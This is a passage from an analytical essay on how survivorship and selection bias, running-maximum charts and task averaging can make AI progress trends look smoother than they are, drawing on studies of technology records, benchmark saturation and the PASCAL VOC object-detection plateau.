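This way of choosing cases makes the smooth ones more informative, because the researchers were looking for jumps and still found no jump of ten years or more in 18 of the 38 trends. In telecommunications, they multiplied the amount of data a link could carry by the distance it covered, and found no such jump between 1840 and 2015. This is one of the better examples of steady progress through several changes in the underlying technology, since the period runs from the telegraph to optical fibre.

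Grace also found that 15 of the trends had a sharp slope change, and that in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Similarly, Epoch AI's index made a small jump and became much steeper when reasoning models arrived. But people had suggested Grace's cases because they suspected jumps, so a trend that changed slope without jumping was less likely to enter the sample. The true association is probably weaker than in this sample.

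Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this problem by starting from a list that other people had made for a different purpose. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one and judged whether its progress had jumped. He thought 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He considered 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the 50 technologies.

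The 24% and 32% measure different things. AI Impacts counted trends, so each case was a particular measure with usable data. Sempere counted technologies, and a technology could qualify through any important measure, even without data. He also set no numerical threshold. He lists printing as a jump, but AI Impacts found the price records too uncertain to call the fall in book prices after the printing press robust.

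To compare the two rates, Sempere guessed that about a third of his 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four in 50, or 8%. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies in which Sempere saw a possible big jump, and found a large, robust jump in three of them. Applying that share to his 12 gives about five in 50, or 10%, though seven cases are very few.

Even this figure may be too high for technologies in general. The Wikipedia list contains technologies that people considered important, and sudden progress can make a technology important. Sempere's list is better than a collection of suspected jumps, but it isn't a random sample of everything people tried.

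Neither rate is much use for forecasting the next three years. AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump per thousand years of trend data, but each such jump equals a century of progress at the previous pace. A two-year jump could ruin a three-year forecast and still be far below the ten-year threshold for AI Impacts' smallest category.

### Models that had to be notable

Epoch AI's database of AI models has a different kind of filter. It grew out of the dataset that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) built for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which found that the compute used to train important models doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. The models' capabilities need not follow the same trend as their training compute.

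To enter the database today, a model must have reliable documentation and a learning component, and somebody must actually have trained it. Epoch AI then marks it as notable if it meets at least one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
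- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

At a recent count, Epoch AI had marked 1,128 of 3,731 models as notable. Only 1,429 of all the models had a figure for training compute, so a chart of compute also leaves out the other 2,302.

The learning requirement excludes expert systems and all other programs written entirely by hand. The database also lacks failed training runs that nobody documented and many working models that few people cited or used. Coverage is particularly thin for the early decades. In June 2026 the database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 later ones, and Epoch AI had drawn the early ones mainly from textbooks and reviews.

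The criterion of historical significance can introduce survivorship bias. Epoch AI notes that many neural network breakthroughs performed worse than other methods, and it includes them because they influenced later work. A method that performed just as badly but had no such influence would not qualify. The criterion makes sense for a history of today's models, but it makes the database a poor source for estimating how often new approaches succeed.

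For a compute chart, the cost criterion needs the most care because it selects on almost the same quantity that the chart displays. Expensive models can qualify on cost alone, while cheaper ones need some other distinction. The minimum cost also rises with that of the most expensive model so far, from $1 million when the record is $50 million to $5 million when it is $500 million. Epoch AI also prefers the version of a model that used the most compute.

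The 2022 paper had no cost criterion, and its citation threshold was only 1,000, which Epoch AI's FAQ still gives. Sevilla and colleagues used their own judgement for models from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to collect citations. Anyone comparing an old chart with a new one should check which selection rule was used for each.

Sevilla and colleagues also made changes after plotting the data. They removed five of their 123 models for using unusually little compute for their time. Such models often came from new areas, such as poker and the card game Hanabi. They then separated a group of unusually large models that began to appear in late 2015. In both cases they picked out the unusual models by eye and chose a numerical threshold to match.

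Separating the large models made the trend lines fit the data better. A single line through all the models from 2016 to 2022 accounts for 33% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, while separate lines account for 48% among ordinary models and 66% among large ones. Some of this improvement is automatic, because dividing points into a high group and a low group leaves less variation within each.

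In a second example, a line fitted to the models that set a compute record between 2016 and 2022 accounts for 66% of the variation. Excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go programs that used exceptional amounts of compute, raises the figure to 93%. It also raises the number of record-setting models from seven to nine, because later models no longer have to use more compute than the Go programs to set a record.

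Sevilla and colleagues warned that their dataset was biased in several important ways. Their comparison with earlier work shows how much the choice of models can affect the estimated doubling time. An analysis of 15 systems by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Alex Lyzhov added seven later models and found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. The acceleration around 2010 is better supported than any of these figures, because it appears whether the modern period starts in 2010 or 2012, and the doubling times since then are similar for vision and language models.

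### A thousand fields with an even chance

Suppose 1,000 fields of research each have an even chance of advancing in any decade, whatever happened in the decade before. About 500 advance in the first decade, 250 of those advance again in the second, and 125 advance in all three. Anyone who studies only those 125 will see an unbroken record of success, even though each still has an even chance of advancing in the fourth decade.

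The result depends on the assumption that all fields have the same chance. If some fields are persistently better than others, a good record is informative. In each row below, the average chance at the start is 50%:

| Chance of advancing in each decade | Fields that advance three times running | Their average chance in the fourth decade |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every field | 125 | 50% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 250 | 80% |
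| 90% for half the fields, 10% for the rest | About 365 | 90% |

The surviving fields have identical records in all three cases, but the number of survivors differs. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many fields there were at the start.

Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) studied a similar problem in finance. In *Survival*, they modelled a stock market as a random walk that ends if prices fall to a fixed floor. Markets that avoid the floor have higher average returns than investors could have expected at the outset, and a higher floor makes this bias larger. Prices in the surviving markets also appear to return to a stable level after moving away from it, because markets that fall too far drop out of the data. Survivorship can therefore make growth in a series look steadier as well as faster.

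*Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* (Goetzmann, 2000) draws on a study of 39 markets. After inflation and before dividends, US share prices rose by 4.3% a year from 1921 to 1996, while the median for other countries was 0.8%. When larger economies are given more weight, the world market outside the United States grew by about 3.4% a year, which makes the gap much smaller.

The starting date made a bigger difference. In 11 emerging markets with earlier records, returns averaged 1.3% a year before the market "emerged" as a recognised destination for foreign investors, and 23.7% afterwards. The METR and Epoch AI series, which both start late, could have a similar problem. But Goetzmann acknowledges that a market may emerge because its economy has improved, and the arrival of large-scale pretraining was also a real change.

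Li and Xu (2002) argued in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle* that the bias in US returns is probably small. A large bias would require a high chance of market failure, which they considered unrealistic given the history of world markets. Similarly, if each of the 1,000 fields had a 95% chance of advancing each time, about 857 would advance three times running, and their perfect record would overstate the true chance by only five percentage points. The size of the bias in AI therefore depends on how often comparable fields stop advancing, which none of these datasets measures.

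### Is AI studied because it succeeded?

AI is, to some extent, a case chosen for its record. Few people would be forecasting its progress in such detail if the last fifteen years had gone badly, and hardly anyone forecasts artificial life in that way. A forecaster who chose AI because of its record can't treat that whole record as independent evidence that the field is special.

However, this kind of selection affects only progress that had already happened when the forecaster made the choice. If someone became interested in AI because of AlexNet's success in 2012, that choice cannot explain the progress that followed. A hold-out test uses the same principle. Some measurements also began well before the current boom. AI Impacts examined computer chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

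The worry would be weaker if some fields kept improving faster than others for lasting reasons. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) covers technologies that account for 97% of US patents. Its estimated rates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for a type of network management. Most of the fastest technologies are based on software, which is encouraging for AI. But the estimates come from patterns in patents rather than measured performance, and a single rate for each technology doesn't show that the differences persist.

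Farmer and Lafond have more direct evidence of persistence. Average yearly changes in log cost ranged from −0.84 for DNA sequencing to −0.01 for carbon black, a pigment. Forecasts also became more accurate when Farmer and Lafond estimated each slope from more years of data, up to the 16 years they tested. One would expect this if each technology had its own fairly stable rate. But these are the same 53 technologies that had to pass a test favouring steady improvement.

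A better test would take its fields from an old document, such as DARPA's 1983 plan. Researchers would measure how much each field advanced in one decade and check whether the fields that advanced most also did so in the next. If they usually did, AI's long record of progress would be much stronger evidence that AI will keep advancing. The test still wouldn't show whether what drives AI progress today will last.

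Such a test would also need measures that register a new method early. Aeroplanes became faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly far enough. When one crossed nonstop in 1919, its average speed was about four times that of the fastest passenger liner, and the record jumped. A dataset limited to the best system of its day can show a similar jump, because a new method may improve for years before it takes the lead.

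## Separating the best result from the field behind it

Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before one of them set an Atlantic record, and nobody could have seen this from the record alone. Most charts of AI progress have the same limitation, because they plot the frontier. If x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the scores of every system tested so far, in order, the frontier is

Mₙ = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The frontier is the best score so far, so a worse result leaves it unchanged. If one system scores 80 and the next four score 75, 71, 62 and 78, the frontier stays at 80, as it would if all four had scored zero.

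### Records without learning

A run of new records looks like evidence that people are learning from earlier attempts, but luck produces records too. Suppose every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, so nobody learns anything. Each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best of them, so the latest one has a 1/n chance of being a record. The expected number of records in N attempts is then

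1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.577

That is about 5.2 records in 100 attempts and 7.5 in 1,000. Krug notes in *Records in a changing world* that the result is the same for any continuous distribution of scores.

Records set by luck alone become rarer as attempts accumulate. The first ten attempts produce about 2.9 of them on average, the next 90 produce 2.3, and the next 900 also produce 2.3. But a steady rate of records doesn't rule out luck if the number of attempts per year is growing. If it grows by a factor of a each year, the chance that a year includes a record settles at 1 − 1/a, which is 50% when attempts double every year.

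Growth in the number of attempts can even make the best score rise in a straight line. If scores follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the expected best of n attempts grows in proportion to ln n for large n. If the number of attempts grows by a constant percentage each year, the expected best score then rises by the same amount each year. If scores are normally distributed, the gains shrink slowly. The expected best is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean after 100 attempts, 3.2 after 1,000 and 3.9 after 10,000.

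Krug describes a test of this explanation on Olympic records. Yang estimated that the population supplying the athletes grew by about 8% between one Games and the next. That growth alone would give each event about a 7% chance of a new record, far too low to explain how often records fell. Better athletes must explain much of the rest.

The same test is harder to run on technology, because failed attempts usually go unrecorded. Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *On the Records*, compared 171 series of records from sports, games, biology and technology, and found that technology improved fastest. They warn that growing participation and real improvement can produce very similar series, which are hard to tell apart without data on the attempts that fell short. They included only series with at least ten new records, which excludes fields that stalled early.

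A forecaster who has the full list of attempts can look at the median score. If the best score is rising only because people are making more attempts, the median should stay the same. If people are learning, the median should usually rise too.

Measurement error can add to the effect of luck. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069 there, with four other models ranked between them. Each copy's score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. A company that tests several versions privately can choose to publish only the highest score, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If the margin of error is a 95% interval, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points above their true level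 on average. An error of this size hardly matters when the frontier has moved by hundreds of points, but it could make a period of no progress look like slow improvement.

### Three paradigms and one straight line

A running maximum can also hide long stalls when one paradigm replaces another. Suppose three paradigms each improve slowly, then quickly, then level off. The score of paradigm i in year t is

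10i / (1 + exp(−(t − m)/2))

where i is 1, 2 or 3, and the midpoint m is year 5, 15 or 25. The paradigms level off at 10, 20 and 30 points.

| Year | Paradigm 1 | Paradigm 2 | Paradigm 3 | Best result | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 18.5 | 2.3 | 18.5 | 8.5 |
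| 25 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 15.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 7.9 |

Sampling the best result every ten years gives 0.8, 9.2, 18.5 and 27.7. A straight line fitted to those four points accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation. Progress is much less steady in the yearly data, where the best result rises by less than a point between years 10 and 15, rises by 8.5 points in the next five years, and barely rises between years 20 and 25.

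The ten-year sample looks straight because each interval contains one complete take-off. A real chart with only one or two points for each driver can look straight too. A forecaster should plot results at intervals much shorter than the usual gap between driver switches, and shouldn't treat a straight line through sparse points as evidence about what happened between them.

The straight line depends on both the running maximum and the even spacing I gave the paradigms' midpoints and ceilings. If the third paradigm arrives ten years late, with its midpoint in year 35, the best result in year 30 is 20.0 instead of 27.7, and the stall is visible even in the ten-year sample.

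The scores below the frontier include warning signs that the frontier does not show. In year 10, the second paradigm scores only 1.5, against 9.2 for the leader, but its score is growing by more than half every year while the leader has almost stopped improving. Separate lines for each paradigm would show both facts. They would also show when the leader is slowing and nothing behind it is growing, which should worry anyone extending the trend.

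Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the airspeed record as a real example. The record rose through three or four generations of technology, beginning with propellers. Each generation improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

### Why averages rise evenly

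Many AI charts combine scores from several tasks, which smooths them much as adding up many independent advances does. Suppose AI's score on each task jumps from 0 to 1 at a single random moment, and these moments are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in the period. After a fraction u of the period, each task has a chance u of having jumped, so the expected average score is also u and rises in a straight line, even though no task improves gradually.

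The scatter around that line has a standard deviation of

√(u(1 − u)/K)

which is greatest halfway through, at 0.5/√K. With four tasks, that is 25 percentage points, which would look very uneven. With 100 tasks it is 5 points. For 38 tasks, the number of benchmarks that Ho and colleagues combined, it would be about 8 points.

This smoothness involves no selection bias, since the chart includes every task and the average rises steadily. It can be a sound basis for forecasting the average, but it is almost useless for predicting when AI will master a particular task.

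*EdgeBench* (2026) shows the effect over hours instead of years. Researchers in ByteDance's Seed group gave AI agents 134 long tasks, including software projects, scientific problems and games, and recorded each agent's best score so far over 12 hours. Scores on single tasks often stayed flat for long periods or rose abruptly. The average score across all tasks followed a smooth curve, which accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation for each of five models, and the fit improved steadily as the researchers added tasks. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the later averages to within one point on a 100-point scale.

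Training can look smooth for the same reason. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) broke down models' overall error during training and found groups of examples on which performance improved suddenly. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, one group corresponded to carrying a digit. The groups improved at different times, so the average error fell smoothly.

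In both studies, though, a single model works or trains under fixed conditions. A driver switch could break the assumption that tasks jump independently. Suppose 100 tasks belong to five groups of 20, and the tasks in each group all jump together. The scatter in the average halfway through is then 0.5/√5, or 22 percentage points, instead of the 5 points for independent tasks. If one driver switch moves every task together, the average jumps as each task does, however many tasks there are.

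*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against large joint jumps. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Reasoning models arrived during that period, yet there was no sudden change from near-total failure to near-total success.

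They also found that newer models had improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. When most tasks share an improvement, averaging can't explain why it is smooth, so this improvement must itself have been fairly modest. But comparing models from 2023 and 2024 with models from 2025 is too coarse to show whether the gain came in one step. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether AI suddenly mastered individual tasks.

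Other measures moved together more clearly. Epoch AI found a steeper trend for reasoning models on three measures: its general index, METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics benchmarks, so combining them would not have hidden the change.

### Bursts and droughts

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studies the attempts below the frontier on a much larger scale. It uses data on 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconductors, protein structures, data science contests and Formula 1. Its AI data cover 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms from Papers with Code, a website that tracked published results. The paper measures time in attempts instead of years.

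Records came in bursts in all nine domains, and most attempts fell within a few long droughts. Records accumulated faster than luck would produce them but slower than they would if every attempt had the same chance of success. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to wait for the next one, so the total number of records varied much more from task to task than it would if records were independent.

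Yin and Wang explain these patterns by treating each solution as a combination of many components, each with its own score. An innovator sometimes makes a radical attempt, which draws new random scores for all the components. Otherwise the innovator takes the best solution so far and redraws one component until it improves, then moves on to the next. After a success, the next component may still be easy to improve, so one record tends to be followed soon by others. If the current component already has a high score, the wait for the next record is likely to be long.

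In this model, the number of records after n attempts grows roughly as n/ln n, provided that innovators make some incremental attempts. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the number of records grows by a factor of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for pure luck and 10 for a constant chance of success.

The model also gives a simple rule for droughts. If the last record came Q attempts ago, the chance of waiting at least w more attempts is approximately

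Q / (Q + w)

as long as w is small compared with the total number of attempts so far. After 20 attempts without a record, there is about an even chance of at least 20 more and a one in four chance of at least 60 more. A forecaster can therefore say something useful about the near future from the time since the last record.

Long-range forecasts are much worse, because a longer record of attempts does little to narrow the range of possible outcomes. If records were independent and grew as n/ln n, their relative spread would fall by a factor of about seven between 100 and 10,000 attempts, but in Yin and Wang's model it falls by a factor of only about 1.4.

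These results apply only partly to a chart of AI progress. If the number of attempts doubles every year, droughts measured in attempts can also double every year while lasting the same amount of time. The AI tasks also have an average of only 27 published algorithms each, which is a short series for testing formulas about large numbers of attempts. Researchers rarely publish methods that perform badly, so records probably look more common in Papers with Code than they were. And since Yin and Wang count records without measuring their size, progress on a task with frequent records could still have been small.

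Yin and Wang tested one further prediction on programming contests. Competitors set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the leading solution at once as when the organisers kept solutions hidden. Yin and Wang think the same could apply to AI. If leading companies keep their best systems private, outsiders can't make small improvements to them and have to rely more on rare leaps. The pace of records could therefore change with how openly companies share their methods, even if the underlying ideas were just as good.

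### Sudden gains in electronic components

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used calendar years, which makes their results easier to compare with AI charts. They assembled 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues and chose 29 capabilities to study in detail, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability, they found the level that only the best 1% of each year's new products reached, and defined the frontier as the highest such level so far.

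A rise in the frontier counted as an advance if it exceeded 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 26%, between one year with enough data and the next. Advances in consecutive calendar years formed one episode. Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) consisted of a single observed year.

Their other main figure measures how much of the improvement came at the start. They took every advance for which they had data for the next two calendar years, giving 73 three-year windows. In each window they divided the first gain by the total gain over the three years, using logarithms. The average share was 79.3%.

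Both figures may sound like strong evidence for a special pattern of bursts and pauses, but a very simple random process gives almost the same numbers. Suppose each capability has a 22.2% chance of an advance every year, whatever happened the year before, and that all advances are the same size. An episode then lasts only one year 77.8% of the time. The expected share of the first gain is

0.778² + (0.222 × 0.778) + 0.222²/3

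The terms cover windows with zero, one or two further advances, and they add up to 79.4%. I chose the 22.2% to match the first figure, but the second follows from it without adjustment.

This calculation doesn't show that the advances were random. Real gains vary in size, and some windows overlap. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that a running maximum creates steps, that missing years can merge several gains into one, and that they did not compare their results with smooth progress or with rare random advances. Their data support the conclusion that single capabilities often improve in large, irregular steps. If those steps come at different times, an average over many capabilities could still rise smoothly.

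M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether the products behind the frontier help to predict its next move. For the typical capability, only 1.46% of products reached at least three-quarters of the frontier level, which left a large field behind it. Using 204 capabilities, they compared a model based only on the frontier's own history with one that added twenty indicators of the mix of products, competition among manufacturers and changes in the range on sale. The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years.

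That counts against the idea that more data about the field will automatically improve a forecast. But these general indicators are a weak substitute for tracking a particular rival technology from its earliest results, and early AI systems built on a new method may never appear in a product catalogue.

### Why a forecaster might follow the maximum anyway

Someone forecasting what the best AI system will be able to do in three years is right to track the maximum. Failed systems don't lower the maximum, and most users don't care which paradigm the best system belongs to. In the three-paradigm example, a forecaster in year 10 could extend the line from 0.8 to 9.2 and predict 17.7 for year 20, when the actual result is 18.5. A more careful forecaster, who saw that the first paradigm was almost exhausted but overlooked the second, would have predicted about 10.

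In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) divided METR's time horizons into the contributions of base models and reasoning, with a separate S-shaped curve for each. They estimated that growth from base models had begun to slow in November 2024 and that growth from reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026. They argued that a plateau was plausible, but said they weren't offering a rigorous forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model released was already above their curve. By November 2026, METR was reporting faster growth than before.

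Ge and colleagues were still right that one technology's rise can hide another's plateau. The later results show that the frontier kept rising, but not whether base models, reasoning or something newer was responsible. In the three-paradigm example, the forecaster who was right about year 20 could use the same method in year 30 and predict about 37 for year 40. Without a fourth paradigm, the actual result would be 30.0. The trend was steady because successors arrived on time, and the third paradigm would not keep rising at that rate by itself.

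For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten's default is to expect it to last about as long again as it already has. A trend that has lasted Q years then has a Q/(Q + w) chance of lasting at least w more years, the same formula Yin and Wang's model gives for droughts. Astral Codex Ten counts seven years of rapid progress since 2019 and gets a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years.

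But the rule is supposed to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which on most of Epoch AI's measures was in 2024. Counting from the first reasoning model in September of that year gives a little over two years and raises the chance to about 47%. The lower figure makes sense only if the forecaster treats the succession of drivers as one continuing process. That requires evidence that new drivers usually arrive before old ones run out, and there have been too few driver switches since 2019 to provide it.

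## Finding the benchmarks that stalled or were dropped

If one driver of progress runs out before the next arrives, scores should stop rising for a while. A forecaster checking whether that has happened has to look at benchmarks that researchers no longer use, because a plateau can disappear from the record along with the benchmark that showed it.

The effect of omitting a benchmark from a chart depends on why researchers dropped it. Omitting a saturated benchmark, where scores stuck at 98% because no system could score higher, makes the chart more accurate, but omitting a stagnant one, where scores stuck at 40% for three years while many teams tried to improve them, removes evidence that progress stopped.

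### How to tell saturation from stagnation

The first step is to estimate the benchmark's ceiling, which is often below 100% because some of the official answers are wrong. Experts can check the official answers to a random sample of the questions that the best system failed. Suppose the best score is 90%, and the experts find errors in 30 of 50 sampled answers. About 60% of the missing 10 points are then out of reach, which puts the ceiling near 94% and leaves about 4 points of room for improvement. With only 50 questions in the sample, the ceiling could be anywhere from about 93% to 95%.

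In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found documented quality problems in 40 of 60 language-model benchmarks, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and test questions that had leaked into training data. They also cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, has tests that reject correct solutions. Scores on such a benchmark can level off well below 100% and look stagnant partly because the faulty tests limit the highest score a model can get.

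The next check is whether the benchmark still separates the best systems. A score of 90% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Two such scores with independent errors must differ by about 2.6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Systems with a smaller gap are effectively tied, but they can tie at 98% or at 40%, so this check is useful only alongside an estimate of the ceiling.

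The last step is to check whether people were still trying to beat the record. A flat record is evidence of stagnation if dozens of attempts failed to beat it, but if nobody submitted anything, it shows only that interest had moved elsewhere.

| | Best score near the ceiling | Best score well below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Many new attempts | Saturated | Stagnant |
| Few new attempts | Probably saturated | Unknown until someone tests newer systems |

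The bottom right cell is the hardest to interpret. Researchers may have abandoned the benchmark because they were stuck, because it was badly made, or because a more fashionable one came along. Running newer systems on the old test would show whether systems have since improved at the task, but not when.

### A survey of 3,765 benchmarks

The broadest historical survey is *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022). It uses computer vision and language processing results from Papers with Code, covering 2008 to mid-2021, to trace how the best score on each benchmark changed.

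| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks with at least one result | 3,765 |
| Benchmarks with results on at least three dates | 1,935 |
| Benchmarks with a long enough run of records to classify | 654 |
| Score histories from those 654 benchmarks | 1,079 |
| Histories with fairly continuous growth | 460 (43%) |
| Histories that rose early and then levelled off | 378 (35%) |
| Histories that stayed flat and then rose sharply | 241 (22%) |

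There are more histories than benchmarks because some benchmarks use several metrics. An algorithm sorted the histories into three groups by the shape of their curves, so the boundaries between the groups are not sharp.

Fewer than half of the histories showed continuous growth, so charts of a few famous tests can make progress look steadier than it was. But the 35% that levelled off include both saturated and stalled benchmarks. The method could not have separated them, because Ott and colleagues rescaled every history so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1. After rescaling, a benchmark that levelled off at 40% looks the same as one that levelled off at 98%.

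The survey itself has a survivorship problem. It classified only benchmarks with at least five record-setting results spread over at least a year. It would therefore miss a benchmark that produced two records and then no more, or one that people gave up on during a long flat stretch, even if newer systems could now solve it. In the 22% with a late burst, somebody kept testing long enough to see it.

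Papers with Code is also incomplete. Ott and colleagues sampled 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets, found new records in 14 of them, and estimated that the site had about a third of all papers with records. Because 14 is a small number, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 55%. Missing records can distort a benchmark's history as well as shorten it. If a benchmark improved in fifteen small steps and the site has only the first two and the last three, steady progress will look like a plateau followed by a burst.

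About half of the benchmarks had results on fewer than three dates, so they never became a measure of progress. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets introduced in 2018 with 20 unpopular ones from the same year. Seven of the popular datasets had a dedicated leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones, and the popular datasets more often came from a leading company or university. Those features were mostly in place before anyone knew how scores would develop, so a good part of the selection of which benchmarks caught on probably has little to do with whether progress was smooth.

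The survey doesn't examine whether researchers abandoned flat benchmarks sooner than rising ones, which is the comparison that would matter most here. Someone could do this with the same data by grouping all the benchmarks active in a given year by recent progress and distance from the ceiling, then counting how many in each group still had new results two years later. If flat benchmarks disappeared much faster than rising ones, that would be direct evidence of survivorship bias.

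### What the saturation index measures

Akhtar and colleagues drew the distinction that the earlier survey lacked. By their definition, a benchmark is saturated if its top models are statistically tied and close to the ceiling, and stagnant if they are tied but the ceiling is still some way off. Their index, however, measures only the tie:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that gap

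An index near 1 means that the top five models are practically indistinguishable. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The standard error of this 1-point gap was 3.4 points by their method, so R, the ratio of the gap to its standard error, is about 0.3 and the index is 0.92.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation. Of those 29, 14 scored at least 0.9, which they call very high saturation. The share scoring at least 0.7 was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but a difference that size could be due to chance.

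The count of 29 depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, as if Math-500 had only 22, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating. With all 500 questions, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the index drops from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as low saturation even though the best model got almost everything right. When they recalculated the index this way for the whole set, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, so the index is better for ranking them than for counting how many are saturated.

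The formula also has no term for the distance to the ceiling, because Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%. They interpret this as stagnation, not mastery, but a forecaster needs the history of the best score to know whether progress stopped. If five companies improve at the same pace, their models can tie at 60% in January and at 79% in December, and the index will be close to 1 both times.

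Progress on a stalled benchmark can resume after a breakthrough. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example. Someone who dropped it during the flat period would have lost evidence of both the stall and the recovery.

Their sample is a poor place to look for abandoned benchmarks. Most of the 60 benchmarks came from a list of 190 that AI developers had used in their reports since 2022. A benchmark from that list had to appear in at least five reports and have an up-to-date leaderboard, so a test that developers tried once or twice and then dropped would not qualify.

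### Object detection before R-CNN

PASCAL VOC was a yearly computer vision contest that ended in 2012. In its detection task, a system had to find every object from 20 classes, such as buses, horses and potted plants, and draw a box around each. The score, mean average precision, is higher when a system finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

Object detection on PASCAL VOC is one of the better documented stalls. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) wrote that performance had "plateaued", and that the small gains between 2010 and 2012 came from combining many systems or slightly altering successful ones. Their own system, R-CNN, picked out about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object, then used a deep network already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection to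 turn each region into features for a classifier. On the 2010 test images, R-CNN scored 53.7%, compared with 40.4% for the best earlier system.

Saturation clearly doesn't explain the plateau, since the best entry in 2012 averaged about 41% over the 20 classes, far below any plausible ceiling. People were also still trying, with 57 detection entries between 2009 and 2012. Three of the top entries on horses in 2012 scored between 49% and 51%, too close to say which was best.

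Progress probably slowed rather than stopped. The contest's organisers rescored every entry from 2009 to 2012 on the same images (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, 2014, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*). They found that the best detection results had risen gradually on most classes, though less strongly than in the easier task of saying which objects an image contains. Girshick and colleagues had some reason to stress the plateau, since they were promoting a new method.

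Some later charts do include it. A University of Washington lecture shows successive best scores of 17%, 23%, 28%, 37%, 41% and 41%, labels the end of the series a plateau, and then adds 53% and 62% for two versions of R-CNN. If the first six scores are a year apart and end in 2012, the record rose by about 6.7 points a year until 2010. At that pace it would have reached 57% in 2013, so R-CNN's 53% made up most of the lost ground without getting ahead of the old trend. A line fitted to all six scores reaches only about 49.5% in 2013 and makes R-CNN a jump of 0.7 years. (The organisers added images every year, so some of the change between contests may come from the test itself.)

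If the 62% dates from 2014, a chart with only the scores from 2007, 2010 and 2014 would hide the slowdown. It would show gains of 6.7 points a year and then 6.3, which is almost a straight line.

The choice of task would also hide the stall. Everingham and colleagues found that the best results in segmentation, where a system labels every pixel, rose at a steady and significant pace through the same contests. Ott and colleagues give ImageNet, the usual choice for charts of computer vision, as their example of continuous growth.

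The organisers thought the contest itself might have held back new ideas. Entrants could sensibly aim for a small improvement on last year's winner, and a promising new method could lose to mature ones before anyone had time to develop it. If they were right, part of the slowdown came from how people competed rather than from the limits of the technology.

### A gap in the record for telephone speech

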